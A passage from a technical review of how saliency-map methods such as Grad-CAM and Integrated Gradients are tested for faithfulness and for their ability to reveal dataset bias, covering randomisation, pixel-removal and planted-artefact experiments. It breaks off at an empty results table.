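Strong activations also tend to remain influential when weights are randomised. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another, and each gets a random weight from a bell curve centred on zero. If the larger one raises the next neuron's input, the smaller one has only about a 3 per cent chance of raising it by more, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers therefore usually still stand out.

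Randomising a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. A ResNet has skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them to that layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) criticises randomisation tests in general because they count an unchanged explanation as a failure even when the altered model can still make meaningful predictions.

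These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has any effect. They don't dispute the test's basic premise. Their arguments about half-random networks don't apply to Guided Backpropagation's result on Inception v3, where the map stayed almost the same after every layer had been randomised. Guided Backpropagation's better score in the blurring test doesn't show that it is faithful to the model, because covering the outline of an object lowers most classifiers' scores, so a method that merely outlines objects could do quite well.

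The noise argument weakens the plain gradient's result, although nobody doubts that the gradient depends on the weights, since in a linear model the two are identical. But Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so noise is unlikely to explain why it passed.

### Repaired versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revised versions of the randomisation test. One, the Smooth version, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, much as SmoothGrad does, before making the comparison. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that no trained layers feed the random ones.

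On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging made gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the bias towards noise is real, but removing it by averaging closed only about a tenth of the gap.

The Efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$, and measures the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

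$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}.$$

The idea is that a random network's outputs are less certain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method did best on all four, and no method's maps became as disordered as random scores, even when the network was fully random.

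The entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not on where they are. If the trained network's map had a hot spot on a hospital tag and the random network's map had an identical spot on the lung, the entropy would not change. The Efficient version avoids SSIM's problem with noise by ignoring location, which is the information a bias audit needs most.

The two revised tests have not settled whether Grad-CAM is faithful to the model. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original, Smooth and Efficient tests to Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the values were all zero or very small. In the original and Smooth tests, this means that the map changed almost completely, the opposite of what SSIM indicated on Inception v3. In the Efficient test, it means that the map's complexity hardly changed. By Hedström and colleagues'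 definition, that is no evidence of faithfulness, although the 2026 study treats low values as good there too. The study suggests that noisy gradients may be the cause of the low values, which fits poorly with Grad-CAM's smooth maps, and concludes that the three tests are unsuitable for the method.

### Object detectors

An object detector finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They computed separate maps for the label and the position of the box, using Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each.

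Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the weight test by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random detector's map still looked like an edge detector's output or had a different texture. The maximum score was 7, including a bonus point. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method.

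The EfficientDet-D0 detector contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to alter and reduces to the plain gradient. Its top score on this detector therefore shows that the plain gradient passes the test, and is little evidence of how Guided Backpropagation would perform in a network with ReLUs.

Tests on Faster R-CNN revealed another problem with SSIM. After randomisation, the model's Guided Backpropagation maps filled with a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image as more weights were randomised, but the SSIM stayed high because the shifted patterns still looked similar.

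The label test used an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes. None of the saliency methods failed, though for some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity. The paper concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but SSD was the only detector used in the label test. The weight test used only 15 images. The study is better evidence that people using heatmaps should repeat the tests on their own models than that particular detectors are easy to explain.

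### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. Recent randomisation tests on them have mostly been run by people proposing a new attribution method or architecture. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of the network DeiT-small from the top down and reported, based on example pictures, that this destroyed its maps.

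In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built HiT, a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches. As they randomised its layers, the correlation between the new and original maps fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. This does not establish their conclusion that the maps highlight the regions the model uses, because a map can change under randomisation even if it was wrong to begin with. A better argument for the maps is that HiT computes its score by adding up patch contributions.

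The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion for transformers. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its own maps before and after full randomisation, which suggests that the maps barely changed. But the rank correlation between patches became negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, against 0.10 by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the maps $(10, 11, 12)$ and $(12, 11, 10)$ rank their three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is $361/365$, or about 0.99.

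The same problem occurs with other similarity measures and in convolutional networks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation looked unchanged by rank correlation (about 1.00) and HOG (about 0.99), while their SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. Only SSIM detected a change here, but it detected little for Grad-CAM on Inception v3. For a bias audit, the overlap between the most highlighted regions is probably the most useful measure, because inspectors look at those regions.

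Similar heatmaps can also come from very different computations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats a backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between the paths in two networks. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their heatmaps looked alike. The heatmaps lost the path information because they add up all the paths that end at each pixel.

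Changing the image is a much weaker test than changing the model. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers of each network and, as a second check, shuffles the image's pixels and measures how much the map changes. An edge detector would easily pass the second check, because shuffling the pixels destroys the edges.

### What follows from passing or failing

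If a saliency map stays the same when the network's weights are randomised, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't reveal a learned bias. A method that fails this way can't be used to find bias in that model on the images where it failed, provided that randomisation changed the network's behaviour and the similarity measure was suitable. Guided Backpropagation's failure on a fully randomised Inception v3 meets both conditions. The map might still reflect the network's architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues note, but an auditor already knows the architecture.

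A saliency method can pass both tests while being far from faithful to the model. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and returned the noise as a heatmap would pass with nearly perfect scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, yet it highlights regions that cannot affect the output of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network.

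The tests also compare networks that differ far more than those an auditor has to tell apart. A random network has learned nothing, but a biased and an unbiased classifier may share most of their features and differ only in how much weight they give to a face or a hospital tag. Tong and Kagal's skewed and balanced classifiers differed in this way, and their Grad-CAM maps looked biased almost equally often.

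## Tests that remove pixels or use known answers

Passing a randomisation test doesn't show how accurate a heatmap is. Researchers have tried to measure accuracy by removing the pixels a map ranks highest, by building images in which they know what the model must use, and by comparing maps with outlines drawn by people.

### Deletion and insertion scores

If a map correctly identifies the pixels that matter most, removing them should quickly lower the class score. A deletion test removes pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest, usually by painting them grey or black, and records the class score after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of those scores, so lower is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

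Suppose three equal regions of an image add 6, 3 and 1 to a class score of 10, and we remove them in the order a map ranks them, most important first. If the ranking is correct, the score goes 10, 4, 1, 0, and the area under the curve is a third of what it would be if the score stayed at 10. If the ranking is backwards, the score goes 10, 9, 6, 0, and the area is two thirds of that maximum.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a related check to support their claim that Grad-CAM is faithful. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared these changes with each method's maps. The rank correlation averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

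Grad-CAM did better than those two methods, but its agreement with occlusion is weak. If the two sets of scores roughly follow a joint bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.254 means that Grad-CAM and occlusion rank two randomly chosen patches in the same order 59 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Guided Backpropagation and 50 per cent for guessing. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, 0.261, but later failed the randomisation tests.

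Occlusion is an imperfect reference, so the low correlations are not evidence against the maps alone. When either of two features is enough for a high score, as with the tag and the lung shadow earlier, occlusion makes both look unimportant. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise the same objection to deletion scores, which will make whichever of the two features is removed first look useless.

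### Retraining after the removal

Removing pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Wang and colleagues consider these two causes hard to separate.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because images with pixels removed look unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still in the images. More than four fifths of the original network's loss of accuracy therefore came from their unfamiliar appearance.

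Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained a network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, repeating the training five times for each setting. A better map should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

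On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random or using an edge detector. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But squaring the scores before averaging, or taking their variance across the copies, did far better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for this to future work.

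They did not test Grad-CAM, but others have tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM did much better than most other methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found it slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, and an earlier method, IBA. The paper suggested that Grad-CAM did better because its maps are smooth, and smoothing InputIBA's maps almost eliminated the difference.

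Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is generally biased towards blurry maps. Blurring a finished heatmap uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

The cause is the shape of the holes left by removing pixels. When Song and colleagues removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random, a retrained network was 71 per cent accurate. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28 per cent. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid hole removes the neighbours too. Blurring the saliency maps also improved the results in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to prevent the shape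 of the removed region from revealing the class. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. Grad-CAM's high rank on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due more to the smoothness of its maps than to their faithfulness.

ROAR has a more serious flaw for detecting bias, because it tests a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies entirely on a hospital tag, although a lung shadow would have worked equally well. A faithful map highlights the tag. ROAR removes the tags and trains a new network, which learns to use the shadow and is just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Zhou and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is one reason they remove pixels in several stages.

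Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of ROAR has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They took this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

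But all 16 features shared a source of noise, so the 12 were suppressors, like the empty corner of the X-ray in the earlier example. Removing them hurt performance because the model relied on them. The test without retraining correctly detected this reliance, while ROAR's result was correct as a description of the data.

### Images with built-in answers

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, controlled which part of an image a model needed instead of removing pixels according to a map. They built a dataset, BAM, of 100,000 images by pasting one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a backpack, into one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy to chance but did not hurt the scene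 network's. A good map should therefore give the object much more importance in the object network than in the scene network. Of the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast between the two networks, while Guided Backpropagation's maps were similar for both.

Yang and Kim also ran an experiment that was close to a test of dataset bias. They trained ten scene classifiers that differed in how many of the scene classes had a dog in every image. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, the dog was a useful clue, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When all ten classes had dogs, the dog was no clue, and removing it lowered accuracy only from 95 to 93 per cent. The importance that Grad-CAM gave the dog closely followed the decline in the dog's usefulness, while the other heatmap methods responded much less.

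This is some of the best evidence for Grad-CAM, because the maps roughly reflected how much each model relied on a spurious signal. But Yang and Kim knew where to measure and had other models for comparison, whereas an inspector usually has neither advantage.

They also tested for false alarms by adjusting the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's output was nearly the same with and without it. With this dog added, most methods gave its region much more importance in more than 80 per cent of the images, although the output barely changed. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

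The BAM results may make Grad-CAM look better than it is. ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, so averaging the gradients does no harm. The pasted objects were also between a third and half the size of the scene, much larger than a hospital tag and large enough to locate on a coarse grid.

BAM shows which of two models should give an object more importance, but not how much. To get a more exact answer, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every image with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges of the picture or dimming its centre. Any network that did much better than guessing had to be using the alteration. Of the 100 ResNet-34 networks they trained, 70 were more than 95 per cent accurate. Almost all the importance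 in these networks' maps should have fallen in the area where the alteration could appear.

None of the five methods tested (Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP) consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of the importance in an area that covered 40 per cent of the image, where a map of random numbers would have placed 40 per cent. The measure is strict, because low importance values spread over the rest of the image reduce the share even if a viewer could easily see a watermark highlighted in the map.

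Zhou and colleagues' other results are harder to excuse:

- As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the alteration, so the share of importance there should have risen. It did so consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.
- No method reliably found the less visible alterations, which are the ones an inspector is most likely to need help with.
- The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. A network can choose a label because there is no watermark, and the correct map then highlights an empty patch.

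Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, removed features without creating images unlike those the model was trained on. They rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and included birds with missing parts in the training data. They could then delete a bird's beak, measure how far the class score fell, and compare that drop with the beak's importance in the saliency map. The comparison assumes that each part contributes separately to the score, which they acknowledge need not be true.

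Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Grad-CAM tended to miss relevant parts, which they think may be because the parts are small. It also seemed to work better on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Of the methods tested on all three networks, Integrated Gradients did best on average.

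These methods all scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. The averaging problem alone would make Grad-CAM score lower on VGG-16, since that problem affects VGG-16 but not ResNet-50's last layer. But VGG-16's finer grid may have mattered more for such small parts.

Tests with known answers use simpler images than most real audits. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses a fully synthetic setting, acknowledges that such tests may look primitive next to real datasets. Yang and Kim defend these tests by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one too. Passing an easy test is less informative about how a method will do on harder ones.

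### Agreement with human outlines

Another common test compares a heatmap with an outline that a person has drawn around the object. It measures either how much the two overlap or, in a version called the pointing game, whether the hottest point falls inside the outline. In a modified pointing game, Selvaraju and colleagues reported 70.58 per cent accuracy for Grad-CAM and 60.30 per cent for c-MWP, an earlier method.

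For a test of saliency maps on chest X-rays, two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally matched the reference outlines better than six other methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++. But on average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 24 per cent lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its score on the pointing game was 29 per cent lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

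These figures show that Grad-CAM is a poor substitute for a radiologist's outline, but they don't show whether it is faithful to the model. The network was very good at detecting support devices, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device only about 36 per cent of the time. The map may be unfaithful and have missed the pixels the network used, or the model may be biased and have recognised something that tends to accompany the devices. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline can't establish which explanation is right.

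When the goal is to find bias, scoring maps by their agreement with human outlines can favour the wrong method, as can judging them by appearance. If a classifier relies only on a hospital tag, a faithful map won't overlap the radiologist's outline at all, and a method that highlights the lungs in every X-ray will score much better. Agreement with human outlines therefore measures localisation and plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is separate reason to think the model uses the outlined region.

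Even an unbiased classifier may not use the whole object. Somani and Prasad point out in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that a map can reflect a model's reasoning and still outline the object poorly, because the model may be able to recognise a bird from its belly alone, or an aeroplane from its wings.

A saliency map can also locate objects correctly while explaining little about the model's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues subtly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 was almost certain it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the right animals, which the researchers counted as robustness. But those maps don't show what made the network choose "airliner".

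### How far the scores agree

A method's rank depends heavily on the test:

| Method | ROAR | BAM | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Near the top on CIFAR-10 | Among the best on all three measures | Tends to miss relevant parts |
| Plain gradient | No better than random | Few false alarms, but little contrast between models | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | No better than random | Highlights a dog that has no effect | Best average of the methods used on all three networks |
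| Guided Backpropagation | No better than random | Similar maps for different models | Not tested |

Some of these differences are expected because the tests measure different things. BAM mostly penalises maps that highlight too much, whereas FunnyBirds also penalises maps that leave something out. But an inspector who chose a method from one column could easily choose differently from another. Hesse and colleagues also found that the methods' ranking changed between networks, even within their own benchmark.

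Two scores can rank the same method differently even when they use the same outlines. Of the nine methods in Somani and Prasad's results for underwater photographs, a version of SHAP had the lowest overlap with the objects, at 0.29, but the second-highest localisation accuracy, at 0.90. Maps from different methods can also differ. On PASCAL VOC, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the same image was often below 0.4, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

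Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that the maps are right. This caution is justified because methods with the same fault can make the same mistake. For example, Grad-CAM and six related methods all highlight areas in the blind zone of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network.

Recent work on transformers has not settled which scores to trust. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and removes them one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. On ImageNet, the paper's own method, BiCAM, did slightly worse than the existing method AGCAM when the most important patches were removed first, with an area under the curve of 0.165 compared with 0.161 (lower is better). BiCAM did better in the reverse order, with 0.548 compared with 0.530 (higher is better), and when the paper combined the two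 scores.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) evaluates models that answer questions about images, using two versions of the insertion and deletion scores. For correctly answered questions on one benchmark, the method AttnLRP does slightly better than FlashTrace on one version but worse on the other.

In a broader comparison of 14 attribution methods and 10 network architectures, *HiLRP* (2026) found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. It also tested Faithfulness Correlation, a score that removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the output with their importance in the map. The score was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where it was defined. Papers proposing new methods still rely on the older types of test. *DAVE* (2026), for example, evaluates its transformer maps by deleting pixels and measuring how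 much of the importance falls inside a box around the object.

Because no score is generally reliable, an inspector can't just pick the top method in a published ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend first testing the chosen method on models trained so that they are certain to use a known feature, to check whether the method highlights it. The result applies directly to the inspector's own type of network and images, but a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a fainter signal.

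## Experiments with artefacts planted in the training data

The most direct way to test whether heatmaps reveal dataset bias is to plant a bias in the training data. Researchers add a spurious signal, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, check that the trained model relies on it, and then examine the model's maps. The legitimate features stay in the images, so the model could still have learned the task properly, as with a real dataset.

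### Birds on skies and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When they showed the network the backgrounds without the animals, it still gave the matching label 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

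They then used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods, which did not include Grad-CAM, with two ideal maps. The first ideal map gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the attribution scores and one that takes their variance, scored below 0.08. The second weights the first by the method's own map of the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could identify a spurious background.

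The second comparison is easier than it sounds, because a method scores well if it draws the background the same way with and without the animal, which an edge detector would largely do too. The variance version of SmoothGrad scored best on this comparison and nearly worst on the first. Neither comparison used a network trained on ordinary backgrounds, so the result shows that the maps included the background, but not that they highlighted it more than an unbiased network's maps would have.

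The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

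Most participants noticed that the biased model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected other defective models more firmly, mainly because they saw wrong predictions. A model trained on wrongly labelled images, for instance, got medians of 1, 2 and 1 with the three kinds of map. A biased model predicts correctly as long as the background matches the label, so its predictions do not reveal the defect.

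### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In the birds and dogs experiment, the researchers tested for a signal they already had in mind. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what the signal is. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class, such as children before puberty in the hand X-rays.

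The spurious score is the share of predictions that switch when the signal is added. A model counted as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The researchers trained five models of each kind from different starting weights and averaged the results. They made the maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The main experiments did not include Grad-CAM, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

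The study has three main measures, each of which uses SSIM to compare two maps:

- The known-signal score compares a biased model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Higher is better.
- The unknown-signal score compares a biased and a normal model's maps of an image without the signal. If it is high, someone who inspects only such images gets no warning.
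- The false-alarm score compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the signal. If it is high, the normal model looks as if it relied on the signal too.

A variant of the false-alarm score compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | Normal model against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
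| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On that scale, all four methods found the known tag, and Guided Backpropagation found it best. The stripes gave similar results.

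The maps hardly matched the ideal for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew where to look. Known-signal scores were between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. The loss of edges is a more likely reason than the size of the blurred area. A network can detect that a background lacks fine detail, but blurring leaves little there for a gradient map to pick out. Size is probably not the reason, because in the 2020 study the plain gradient scored 0.62 against an ideal map that also covered the whole background.

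The failure on blur is less certain because the paper's appendix gives different figures for the hand X-ray models with blur, ranging from 0.49 to 0.92, under a label that appears to mean the same comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### False alarms on unbiased models

In the 2022 study, normal models' maps often matched the ideal map for the tag nearly as well as biased models' maps did. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for the biased models and 0.48 for the normal ones. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the biased models and 0.76 for the normal ones, so anyone using this score to identify the biased model would have picked the wrong one.

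Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-signal scores and also the highest false-alarm scores, as Nie and colleagues' analysis would predict.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods assign importance to the tag even when the model ignores it. But SSIM is a poor way to establish this. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, so a blank heatmap would score close to 1 without highlighting the tag. Part of the similarity between the normal models' maps and the ideal map may come from the blank areas they share.

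Schaaf and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the share of importance that fell on the signal itself. This measure clearly separated their biased models from the unbiased ones. But their ball was an easier target than a face, and Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted faces even in Tong and Kagal's balanced model.

### Whether images without the signal give a warning

For the tag, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had unknown-signal scores between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks. On the scale used by Adebayo and colleagues, these scores indicate mostly weak similarity: the biased models' maps looked quite different from the normal models' maps, even on images without a tag. They nevertheless interpret the scores as a failure to reveal an unknown signal, although by their own definition only a high score means that the inspector gets no warning. Only Guided Backpropagation,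 at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly failed.

This doesn't mean that the other three methods succeeded. Two normal models trained from different starting weights may also produce maps with a similarity of only 0.4, in which case bias does not explain the difference. The study had five normal models per task but does not report how similar their maps were to each other. An inspector also has only one model, with no normal model's map for comparison, and its map may not look suspicious by itself. For example, Bacha and George found that Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in a picture without the planted patch, as a viewer would expect from a normal model.

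Cardozo and colleagues criticise the three measures more generally. For a task with hearts, ovals and a planted stripe, they made one set of ideal heatmaps and one of random noise. The ideal maps highlighted the stripe for biased models and the shape for normal ones. They had a known-signal score of 1.000, and the noise had 0.965. On the unknown-signal and false-alarm measures, the ideal maps scored about 0.99 and the noise 0.996. The measures therefore barely distinguished noise from ideal maps. In Adebayo and colleagues' own check, however, two random images had an SSIM below 0.00023. The two studies probably scaled their maps differently, which could explain the gap because the constants in the SSIM formula hide differences between very faint maps.

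Cardozo and colleagues propose instead the Explainer Divergence Score, which is their classifier's accuracy at telling biased models' heatmaps from unbiased ones'. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased models. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. With Integrated Gradients on images of flat shapes, its accuracy was 83 per cent for a stripe, 80 per cent for a square (as mentioned above) and 72 per cent for noise spread over the whole image. On images of three-dimensional shapes, its accuracy was at least 98 per cent for all three signals.

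However, the maps may not give an inspector the information they need. On images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class tied to it, the classifier could tell biased from unbiased models with only 49 per cent accuracy using the artificial ideal heatmaps, because the two models' maps should look the same there. With real maps of the three-dimensional shapes, it reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on such images. It can't have used a highlighted stripe, but it may have recognised some side effect of training on altered images, which would distinguish the models without showing anyone what the bias was.

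### Comparison with twelve normal models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the baseline that Adebayo and colleagues' unknown-signal measure lacks. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They then measured how far a suspect model's map $z$ was from the normal models' maps $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$ of the same image, relative to how far the normal maps were from each other:

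$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to the } z_i}{\text{average distance between the } z_i}.$$

The distance measure was LPIPS, which compares images by the internal activations they produce in another network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. A method counted as detecting a suspect model if that model's average score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images was higher than every normal model's.

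For four of the suspect models, the number of the correct class was printed in the bottom right corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the training images. Six others had a backdoor, meaning that a small planted pattern made the model give a wrong label.

| Method | Models with printed numbers detected | Models with backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
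| Guided Backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

Grad-CAM's result for the printed numbers is close to what chance would produce. If the four suspect models had been normal, one of them would have had the highest score of all 16 models a quarter of the time. The chance of all four ranking above the 12 normal models, as they did with Integrated Gradients, would have been only 1 in 1,820. A planted bias can therefore change Integrated Gradients maps of ordinary images more than those maps vary between normal models. This supports the more favourable reading of the 2022 scores, at least for that method, although an inspector would need a dozen normal models for comparison.

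Denain and Steinhardt also report the probability that a random image with the signal scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For the printed numbers, Grad-CAM achieved 53 to 55 per cent, which is indistinguishable from guessing with this number of images. Integrated Gradients achieved 77 to 85 per cent for three of the models but only 42 per cent for the one trained with a number on every image, which is surprising because that model should rely on the numbers most.

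Grad-CAM did much better on backdoors, at 95 to 99 per cent, but this comparison is easier than it looks because the maps were explaining different labels. Each map explained the class its own model predicted, and a backdoor pattern changes the suspect model's prediction but not the normal models' predictions. The changed label would alert an inspector even without a map.

Denain and Steinhardt point out that the test as a whole was easy, because real models differ in much more than their random seed. They therefore regard a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. Grad-CAM did just as badly on the printed numbers when distance was measured with two other versions of LPIPS, detecting one model in four with each.

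### The blinded study with 200 people

The comparisons so far used software to read the maps, but Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw TCAV scores for concepts, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

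| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Biased model, not warned | Biased model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
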